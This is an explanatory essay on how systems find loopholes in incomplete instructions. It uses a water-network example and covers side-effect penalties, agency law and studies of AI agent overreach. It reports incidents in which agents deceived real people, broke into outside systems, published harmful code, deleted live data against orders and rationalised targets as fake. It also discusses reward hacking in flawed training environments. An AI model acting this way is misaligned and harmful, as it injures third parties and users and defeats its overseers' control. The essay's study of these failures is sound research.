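The water network shows what can happen when a council rules out harmful plans one by one. In this simplified example, losses are directly proportional to pressure, which is now 50 metres of head. Hydrants need at least 42 metres. Repairs cost £1 million for every 5% they cut from losses at the time of the repair. The system looks for the cheapest way to cut losses by 20%.

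Repairs alone would cost £4 million, twice the council's limit. Lowering the pressure to 40 metres would achieve the whole 20% at no cost, but would leave the hydrants 2 metres short. Suppose an engineer notices this, and the council forbids the system from setting the pressure below 42 metres.

Lowering it to 42 still cuts losses by 16%. That leaves 84% of the original losses, and the system must remove about 4.8% of those to reach 80%. Repairs would do this for about £0.95 million, which the council would gladly pay. But a showground on the edge of town, which people use a few weekends a year, accounts for 5% of the remaining losses. Closing its main would stop those leaks at no cost and without disconnecting any household.

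The showground's hydrants now have no water at all. A person would probably take the new rule to forbid this, but a harness that checks pressure settings would let it through, because the system has closed a valve and has not set any pressure below 42 metres. The council may need further rules:

| Latest rule | Cheapest route to 20% | Cost | Effect on hydrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three prohibitions | Lower pressure to 40 metres | Nothing | Weak across the town |
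| No pressure setting below 42 metres | Set 42 metres and close the showground main | Nothing | Dry at the showground |
| No main closed for more than a day at a time | Set 42 metres and close the showground main for 23 hours in every 24 | Nothing | Dry at the showground for all but an hour a day |
| No main closed except for repairs | Set 42 metres and repair leaks | £0.95 million | Adequate |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when a designer penalises a system's highest-ranked plan, the system may turn to the most similar plan outside the penalty. Its main example is an imaginary AI system with the goal of making people happy. When the programmers penalise giving people heroin, the system considers cocaine. When they penalise all known drugs, it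 considers inventing a new one, and later paying people to administer heroin or advertising the drug so that people take it voluntarily.

The pattern occurs only if the system selects plans for their consequences, so that whatever made the blocked plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive. It also requires that there be too many alternatives for the designers to check, and that they have no complete definition of what they want. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can inspect the other eight, but nobody can inspect every alternative to lowering the pressure in a real town. Arbital adds that people often behave this way too, so when a government outlaws a profitable practice, a barely legal version tends to replace it.

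Patching worked in the water example because the council kept adding rules until the system had no easy alternatives left. In general, the council needs enough rules to block every harmful route that is easier than the acceptable one, and it may learn of each route only after the system has tried it. For this reason, Arbital recommends listing acceptable kinds of plan instead of starting with every plan the system can generate and ruling out the bad ones.

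A larger repair budget would not necessarily help, because the operator's instruction to minimise losses allows the system to combine free measures with paid ones. Before the council restricted closures, the system could set the pressure to 42 metres, close the showground main and spend the full £2 million on repairs, cutting losses by about 28%.

Heavier penalties may not change much either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes tests in which language models looked for loopholes in systems of rules. The researchers varied the penalty for bad outcomes from zero to 20 times the standard number of points, and also tried several ways of restraining the models during training. The restraints narrowed or slowed the search for loopholes but did not fundamentally change what the models were optimising, and heavier penalties had a similar effect.

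### One penalty for all side effects

Some researchers have tried to replace the growing list of prohibitions with one general rule, which penalises an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the two best-known versions. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach states it could otherwise have reached. This encourages it to prefer reversible actions. Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises an action that greatly changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's adjusted reward for an action a is

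R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R(a) is the ordinary reward for the action. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking the action, Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do after waiting one step instead, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals need not include what the designer values. The idea is that an action with large effects on many goals will probably affect the designer's goals too.

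The approach worked well in small test environments. In one grid world, the shortest path to the agent's destination involved pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. An agent with an ordinary reward took that path. With either penalty, the agent took a longer path that left the box movable, although nobody had specified that the box mattered. Turner and other colleagues later tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a larger game with evolving patterns of cells. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused.

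The same penalty could work badly in the water network. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to fill the reservoir and to flush the northern mains, with these invented values:

| Action | Filling the reservoir | Flushing the northern mains | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Lowering the pressure | 9.9 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Replacing a leaking main | 11 | 9.5 | 1.25 |

The system can raise the pressure again within minutes, so lowering it hardly affects what the system can do later. A new main is permanent, and the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so the repair incurs more than 12 times the penalty of weakening the hydrants. Weak hydrants harm a fire crew that arrives before anybody turns the pressure back up, but the formula measures only the system's abilities. An engineer could add firefighting as an auxiliary goal, but only if they had already thought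 of the hydrants.

The quantities in the formula are also hard to calculate for real agents. A researcher can work out what remains possible after each move in a grid world, but not after an email to a contractor. The formula needs a definition of doing nothing, and it is unclear what that means for a system that already controls a running pump. The weight λ is hard to set, because a low value permits harmful actions and a high one prevents useful ones.

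*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses some of these problems. It replaces the Q values with any suitable scoring function and adjusts λ while the agent operates, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. This makes the method easier to apply outside a grid, but somebody still has to decide what the score measures. If the score ignores hydrants, the council's guarantee will not cover them.

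Researchers have also penalised particular steps an agent takes towards its goal. *RLVP* (2026) reports that when training used only these penalties and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run. The agents avoided penalties by doing nothing useful. The paper recommends keeping the reward for the outcome, and rewarding agents for following a rule as well as penalising them for breaking it. This seems a sensible way to enforce rules that someone has already written, but it doesn't provide rules where none exist.

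### The AI Security Institute's cyber test

In July 2026, AI agents targeted real people during a simulated exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models and later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those attempts. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected.

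| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people who could approve it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security staff had noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

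AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyber misuse. Mistakes in the set-up also led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. This resembles the water example, where the spending limit ruled out repairs as a complete solution and left the system to look for other options. But the mistakes don't explain every case, because in some runs agents went outside the scope even though they had the instructions they needed to succeed within it.

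AISI concluded that the agents used deception to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and nobody had specifically told them not to. AISI explains that with models trained to behave well, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". Experienced testers left out the prohibition because earlier models had not seemed to need it. AISI also acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models became more capable.

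The figures don't establish how often agents would do this elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material an earlier agent had left, so the ten runs were not independent.

Experts also disagree about what the incident shows. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the agents did what their testers had asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Both can be right, because the testers asked for hacking but wanted it confined to the simulated network, and the agents went outside that network in search of a solution.

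### Whether understanding people prevents a literal search

The mathematical models assume that a system gives no weight to anything its goal leaves out. One could object that language models are different because they have learned from human writing that towns need working hydrants and that strangers don't want anyone to deceive them. A system that understands this can fill in the attributes its goal leaves out, as a new engineer would, and doesn't need to search through every literal reading of its instructions. A commenter on Arbital's page makes the related argument that maximising an explicit goal minus a few penalties looks like such an unpromising design that reasonable people will build something else.

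The incident partly supports this objection. In 112 of the 122 runs, AISI found no unsanctioned actions, although the agents had open internet access and no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. Five of the seven models stayed within scope in every run. A system that ignored everything unstated would presumably have strayed more often, at least when it believed the intended route was closed.

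The agents that did stray may have wrongly believed that their targets were fictional, so that deceiving them would harm nobody. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that the targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but gave invalid justifications. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

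The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to explain that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The newspaper adds that the model never made the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing that a target was real. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in each direction, but these all favoured continuing with the task.

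Other models did better in one comparison, so the behaviour is not inevitable. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the task from a point in the original record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. Each replay started from a point that had already led to an attack, so the 83% is not an estimate for fresh runs. The comparison also does not show whether the other models had better judgement or were just less able to find and carry out such a plan. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several developers.

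The evidence therefore counts against the strong form of the objection, which holds that a system that understands people will act on that understanding. Mythos 5 could often recognise the harm when asked, but this did not reliably stop it. Training that rewards persistence may be part of the reason. The search for a way to reach the goal may also extend to the model's own reasoning, so that it adopts a convenient belief about the facts when an objection blocks its plan. An AI system running a water supply could correctly tell the council that hydrants need 42 metres of pressure, then lower the pressure to 40 after persuading itself that the hydrants on its map are no longer in use.

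## How AI agents behave when instructions are silent or unclear

Outside hacking tests like the AI Security Institute's, most agents do routine work such as sorting email, booking travel and maintaining software. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested agents on such work with incomplete instructions, and both found that the agents often overreached.

### Overreach in everyday tasks

Zhang and colleagues turned each of their 44 real cases of overreach into a task an agent could carry out, then made variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks in ten fields, including healthcare, finance and entertainment. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent can find the answer by reading the forum, but it can also post there from the user's account, though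 she has not authorised it to do so.

Every task has an authorised route to completion, but no access control blocks the unauthorised one. Like the water system with an engineer's login, the agent can do more than it is authorised to do. Another language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it.

The researchers ran each task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. The rate was almost the same among runs in which the agent completed the task (19.1%), so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorisation.

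Overreach tended to recur on the same tasks. The researchers ran every combination of model, effort and harness three times on 30 of the tasks, and 24.3% of these pairings of agent and task produced overreach at least once. If overreach occurred at random in a fifth of runs, the figure would be nearly half. An operator can therefore learn something by trying an agent on a task a few times before relying on it for that task.

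Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. Their design doesn't support that, because they started from cases that had gone wrong and put some pressure on the agent in every task. Comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate:

| Comparison | Overreach in the first condition | Overreach in the second |
|---|---|---|
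| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure or malicious injection | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| Overreach that does direct harm or does none | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

The figures for reasoning effort are nearly identical, but two models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning can help an agent notice a boundary, but it may also help the agent justify crossing it.

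The second comparison uses 87 pairs of tasks that differ in the kind of pressure. Under malicious injection, planted text orders the unauthorised action or forges an approval for it. Ordinary pressure involves no hostile party. For example, the permitted route may take more steps than an unauthorised shortcut, or a colleague with no authority may describe an extra step as urgent. Agents overreached more under ordinary pressure than under malicious injection, with all four models and in all three harnesses. One possible reason is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas nothing about a tedious procedure looks suspicious. An AI running a water system might likewise refuse a forged order to open a valve, yet skip a slow safety check because a repair crew is waiting.

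The third difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). If the agents held back mainly to avoid harm, they should have overreached much less when doing so would cause harm. Tests that count only harmful outcomes would have missed over a third of the overreach in the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues do not report separate rates for tasks in which the user stated the boundary and tasks in which the user only implied it. But they screened the agent's materials to exclude anything that revealed the boundary, and in most tasks the agent had to infer it from words in the request such as "suggest" or "consult". The tasks that come closest to stating a boundary are those in which a standing setting conflicts with the user's latest instruction. The 19.2% is therefore mainly evidence about the specification gap, and it doesn't show how often the same agents would have broken an express ban.

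### Whether asking prevents overreach

The agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and in those runs they overreached about a third less often. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents, rather than the researchers, decided when to ask, and whatever led an agent to ask may also have made it careful. For example, if a task makes the boundary easy to notice, an agent is more likely both to ask about it and to respect it.

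After the researchers adjusted for model, harness, level of effort and field of work, the odds of overreach were still 40% lower when the agent had asked a question. This adjustment doesn't compare runs of the same task with and without a question. To establish that asking reduces overreach, researchers would have to make agents ask in randomly chosen runs and prevent them from asking in the others.

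In 313 runs, the agent both overreached and asked the user a question. In 214 of these, it asked only after its first unauthorised action. Asking before acting may therefore prevent overreach more often than the 14.0% suggests, or the agents that ask may be more careful.

Even if asking causes the improvement, a council might gain less from being asked. The simulated user was always available, knew which actions were unauthorised, and refused each one the agent proposed. A real council may take weeks to answer, and the council in the earlier example recognised a dangerous change only one time in ten.

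### Vague targets and possible damage

An instruction can leave out several things at once, and AuthorizationBench doesn't measure the effect of each. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, do this for programming agents that maintain software and servers. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, published in July, contains 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or undoing a faulty release. The researchers wrote each instruction in 32 versions, varying three features:

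- how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels)
- how exactly the user identifies the object to act on (four levels)
- how much damage a mistake could do, from a contained test system to a shared live one (two levels)

This gives 69 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 2,208 prompts. Within each family, the computer environment and the correct action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording. The agents could act without confirming anything, and a program then checked what they had changed.

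How clearly the user identified the target made the most difference. The wording ranged from the object's full, unique name to a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects.

| | Exact target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Of those, safe successes | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Of those, runs that changed a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Of those, runs that exceeded the necessary scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

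The last two rows overlap because one run can contain both errors. Safe successes fell partly because of the study's design. When several objects fit the description and only one counts as correct, most guesses will fail however capable the agent is. The more revealing result is that the agents acted nearly as often when they had to guess as when they did not. At the vaguest level, 54% of all runs ended with a change that was wrong or too broad.

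Vague wording about the action did less harm. In runs where the agent acted, the rate of safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4% as the user's intent became less clear. An agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it.

The amount of possible damage had almost no effect on whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or live ones, and about 43% of those actions were safe successes in both cases. Under the earlier formula for choosing a default rule, by contrast, a larger possible harm H should make an agent more likely to ask. The test of damage is weaker than the others because it has only two levels, but none of the five combinations of model and harness responded much to the level of damage.

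The paper's headline figure needs some care. Its abstract puts boundary violations at 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those are percentages of the runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Two of the combinations show why the difference matters:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | 48.4% of runs | 83.0% of runs |
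| Overstepped, of runs in which it acted | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Overstepped, of all runs | 27.0% | 46.3% |
| Safe success, of all runs | 21.4% | 36.8% |
| Asked a question instead of acting, of all runs | 44.5% | 1.7% |

The two agents were equally likely to overstep when they acted. DeepSeek-v4 acted more often, so it did more damage overall but also completed more tasks safely. A council that compared agents only by how much work they finished would choose DeepSeek-v4.

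The harness affected how often an agent asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in its developer's harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the developer's harness makes it easier to ask questions by providing a tool specifically for that, but they did not test this.

Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while a dangerous action with a clear target does not. If this pattern holds outside software, the water system's AI agent would be more likely to ask which of two valves an engineer meant than whether lowering the pressure would leave fire crews short of water.

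Agents also exceeded the necessary scope more often when a task involved shared controls. When a task concerned a single object, such as a file or an issue in a tracker, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the area of work. The rate was 59.8% for the controls that direct traffic and deploy software, and 77.2% for infrastructure settings such as capacity and alerts. Because these controls are shared, a change made for one purpose affects everything that depends on them.

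The models in this study are smaller or older than today's leading ones, and newer models may overstep less often. AuthorizationBench, which used more recent models, still found overreach with every combination it tested.

### Incidents sorted by what the user had told the agent

Real incidents differ in how much the user's instruction had settled. An agent can overreach where the instruction is silent, where it implies a limit that nothing enforces, or where it expressly forbids the action:

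| Incident | What the user had told the agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs, February 2025 | To find cheap eggs, with nothing about buying them | Bought a dozen |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | To work on a task in a test environment, with no express limit to that environment | Deleted live data and backups |
| Replit, July 2025 | To change nothing during a freeze | Deleted a live database |
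| A Meta researcher's inbox | To do nothing until she agreed | Deleted messages in bulk |

A *Washington Post* columnist was trying out Operator, an agent from OpenAI, when it bought eggs for about $31, including delivery and fees. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before making a purchase, which was a sensible default for when the user hasn't said what to do, but the agent failed to follow it.

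The startup PocketOS lost its data when an agent found an overly powerful token. According to Ji and colleagues, the user meant the agent to stay within the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. A human engineer would probably have understood this limit from the task, but the instruction did not include it.

In the Replit case, the instruction was clear. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company's programming agent deleted a founder's database during a freeze on code changes and other actions, then reported that it had done so without permission. More detailed instructions would hardly have helped, because the founder had already forbidden the action and the agent could describe the rule correctly after breaking it.

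Some cases fall between these groups. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent called Kiro, which Amazon had assigned to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, and it bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China was then down for about 13 hours. The approval rule came from the company's procedures, and perhaps nobody thought to repeat it in the task instructions.

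An agent can also lose an express prohibition while it is working. By the time the Meta researcher's agent began deleting messages, its memory system had dropped her instruction to wait. The agent breached that instruction, but given the information the model had left, it would have looked like a gap in the instructions. A council that finds an agent has broken a rule should therefore check whether the agent still had the rule in its context at the time.

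### How far the incident collections can be trusted

These cases show that each kind of overreach happens, but not how often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents (separate from the 44 cases behind AuthorizationBench) in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Twenty-five also involved deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have misled a user who looked closely. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

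What the catalogue contains depends heavily on who publishes. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, supplied 21 of the 44 incidents, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. The difference mostly reflects how much Anthropic discloses, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents overreach seven times as often as OpenAI's. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, in which staff found more than 100 cases of cheating and picked the most interesting. Companies contributed the last two anonymously. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

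METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also uses the word "overreach" more narrowly than Zhang and colleagues do, defining it as how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. An agent that lowers the water pressure without realising that anybody would object has entered the specification gap but has not overreached in METR's sense. METR found that agents routinely overreached or deceived on hard tasks, to finish them or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

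User reports give a different picture. Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorted them and found 4,367 posts that described an agent failing to carry out a task as its user expected. These contained 6,623 separate failures, including:

| Type of failure | Reports | Share of all failures |
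|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Acting outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asking when it should have proceeded | 81 | 1.2% |

Users complained more often about agents that ignored an explicit instruction than about the next two most common kinds of overreach combined. But a broken instruction is easy to recognise and annoying enough to post about, while a user may not notice an agent quietly doing something she never considered.

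Mittal and colleagues checked this source of bias by surveying 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios describing several kinds of failure and reported whether they had experienced them. How often users had experienced a type of failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). Participants also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. Five of the 17 people asked about AI systems bypassing safety controls had experienced it, although it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports. So the Reddit figures are useful for finding kinds of failure, but they are a poor guide to how common each one is.

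News coverage filters incidents in another way. Wang and colleagues assembled 695 incidents from two public databases, which mostly record cases reported in the press, and excluded any in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. That rule suits a study of failures, but it would leave out a case like the one in which an agent archived a woman's unimportant emails without permission. The search also missed some qualifying incidents. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records they had set aside and found that 23 qualified.

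All three collections would miss the weak hydrants until there was a fire. The system might not know that anyone objected, residents would have noticed nothing to complain about, and newspapers would have no harm to report.

### Unclear scope or reckless agents

Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour better instructions would prevent. Anthropic has changed its own answer for the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems over an internet connection left open by mistake.

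Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the set-up. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). It says Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

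By 31 August, Anthropic had also cited the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. There Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that in July it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The later account is more credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own products, though Anthropic was still investigating itself. It has also engaged METR to investigate independently.

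The September experiments support each explanation for a different model. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's researchers replayed the record up to its attack on the fictional target's real namesake, changed one detail, and counted how often the model continued to engage with the company's systems:

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was a real, established business | 67% |
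| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this changed nothing. The two cues about authorisation had a large effect, and most of the remaining activity after the company's notice was only reading. The model had apparently treated silence about scope as permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. The July explanation looks largely right for this model.

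It fits Claude Mythos 5 much less well. In an incident separate from the AI Security Institute's, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that everything it saw was part of a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

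The researchers then strengthened the evidence that the target was real. At one decision point, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful route about as often as before. The model abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet.

A reminder of scope often stopped Mythos 5, but the effect faded quickly. The researchers inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, 55% after one further turn of its own work, 45% after two, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An operator who writes the council's prohibitions at the top of a prompt can't assume that the model will follow them as reliably hundreds of steps later.

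These reminders may have come too late, since the model was already committed to an attack, but a clear scope from the beginning might not have been enough either. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, the task had a stated scope and the only solution lay outside it. Mythos 5 still took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

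These percentages probably overstate the danger. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model correctly wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. But the behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs that an agent could not complete within its limits, Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

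The original prompts were also at fault for stating that the model had no internet access instead of telling it to stay off the internet. When the statement proved false, no rule against using the internet remained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions instead of claims about the environment. A water operator makes the same mistake by telling the system that it cannot control the hospital's supply when the rule is that it must not.

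### How training may encourage persistence

If some models continue past a stated scope, this may be partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Developers call each task, with its software and scoring rule, an environment. Some environments are flawed because a model can get a high score by cheating, or can succeed only by cheating. Training in them can teach a model to treat obstacles, including rules, as things to get around.

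According to Anthropic's August account, such environments got into its training because, by the spring of 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them. Automated monitors flagged some flawed ones, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. In that time it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and returned them to training only after repairs.

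To test the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. The model pursued high scores strongly and would take harmful actions to get them. In simulated tests, it broke out of its isolated environment and attacked internal and third-party systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models showed nothing as severe. In one later simulation, a model trained in this way attacked an outside company's platform in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did.

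Comparing the model before and after training gives good evidence that training on flawed environments can produce this behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because the researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, whereas flawed environments were only part of the normal mix. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder forms of it appeared in 3.4% of the model's training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end. One would not expect this decline if the training had been rewarding it.

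One finding closely resembles the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that reckless or dishonest conduct was acceptable because the websites or applications it was using were fake. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, and a flaw had made some of those tasks impossible to solve as intended.

Persistence also depends on whether an agent has an acceptable way to stop. The third model in the July incidents, an unreleased research model, began looking for other systems after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model it could end the task without penalty if it explained why the task had become impossible, the model gave up within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making the target unreachable,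 but a fault in the harness kept the session running. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's system.

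## How gaps are filled from purpose, custom and law

People also work from incomplete instructions, mostly without overreaching. If the water council had asked an experienced engineer to cut losses by 20%, she would probably have checked the hydrants before lowering the pressure, though nobody had mentioned them. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has settled rules for deciding what they may do when their instructions don't cover a situation.

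### What an agent may reasonably believe

American judges often turn to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the case law. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she "reasonably believes" that the principal wishes her to do so. The belief must also accord with the principal's manifestations, the words or conduct that express the principal's wishes.

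A sincere belief can fail this test. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a text for law students, recommends checking whether the belief is reasonable and whether it comes from something the principal said or did. If an AI system persuades itself that the hydrants on its map are out of use, its belief is unreasonable. A system that correctly guesses that members would welcome fines for garden sprinklers still has no authority to issue them, because the council has done nothing to express that wish. Legal authority therefore covers less than W, the set of actions the council would accept on reflection.

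The test applies when the system acts, so facts that emerge after the council's vote matter. Under section 3.09, authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the council expressly allows lower pressure in one district, and a tall block of flats later opens there. The system should stop lowering the pressure and tell the council, even though nobody has withdrawn the permission.

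Express authority comes from the principal's words. The resolution expressly authorises cutting losses but does not mention pressure. The water department's policy lists pressure control as a standard method, and under section 8.09, instructions from people the principal has designated also count. If the council left the choice of methods to the department, the system has fair grounds to believe it may lower the pressure to some extent.

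Implied authority covers steps that the principal's instruction leaves out. Section 2.02 extends an agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook illustrates the limits with a request to repair a car's brakes. The owner need not authorise each turn of a socket wrench, but the request hardly allows the repairer to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering the necessary parts is a bigger step than using the wrench, but it plainly serves the repair.

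A reasonable agent also uses custom to interpret instructions. Many water networks already manage pressure to reduce leaks, so an engineer could fairly regard modest pressure reductions as incidental to the council's goal. Custom can also limit that permission. If engineers normally consult the fire service before lowering the pressure, the implied authority covers only reductions made after consulting it.

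The official commentary on section 2.02 adds that an agent should doubt her authority for acts that are unlawful, or that carry serious legal consequences the principal never discussed. In England and Wales, the statutory duty to keep up the pressure in mains with hydrants gives the system a reason for such doubt. These rules sort the changes it might make to the water pressure roughly as follows:

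| Change | Basis for authority | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting one valve for two hours to mend a main | Necessary to the goal | Yes |
| A small reduction at night, after checking the hydrants | Incidental, by custom | Probably |
| An 18% reduction, without checking the hydrants | Depends on whether a reasonable agent would have checked | Doubtful |
| An 18% reduction, knowing that the hydrants will run weak | None, because no reasonable agent would think the council wanted it | No |

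Ignorance protects an agent only when it is reasonable, and a system with the flow data for the whole network has little excuse for not doing the calculation.

### Approval after the event

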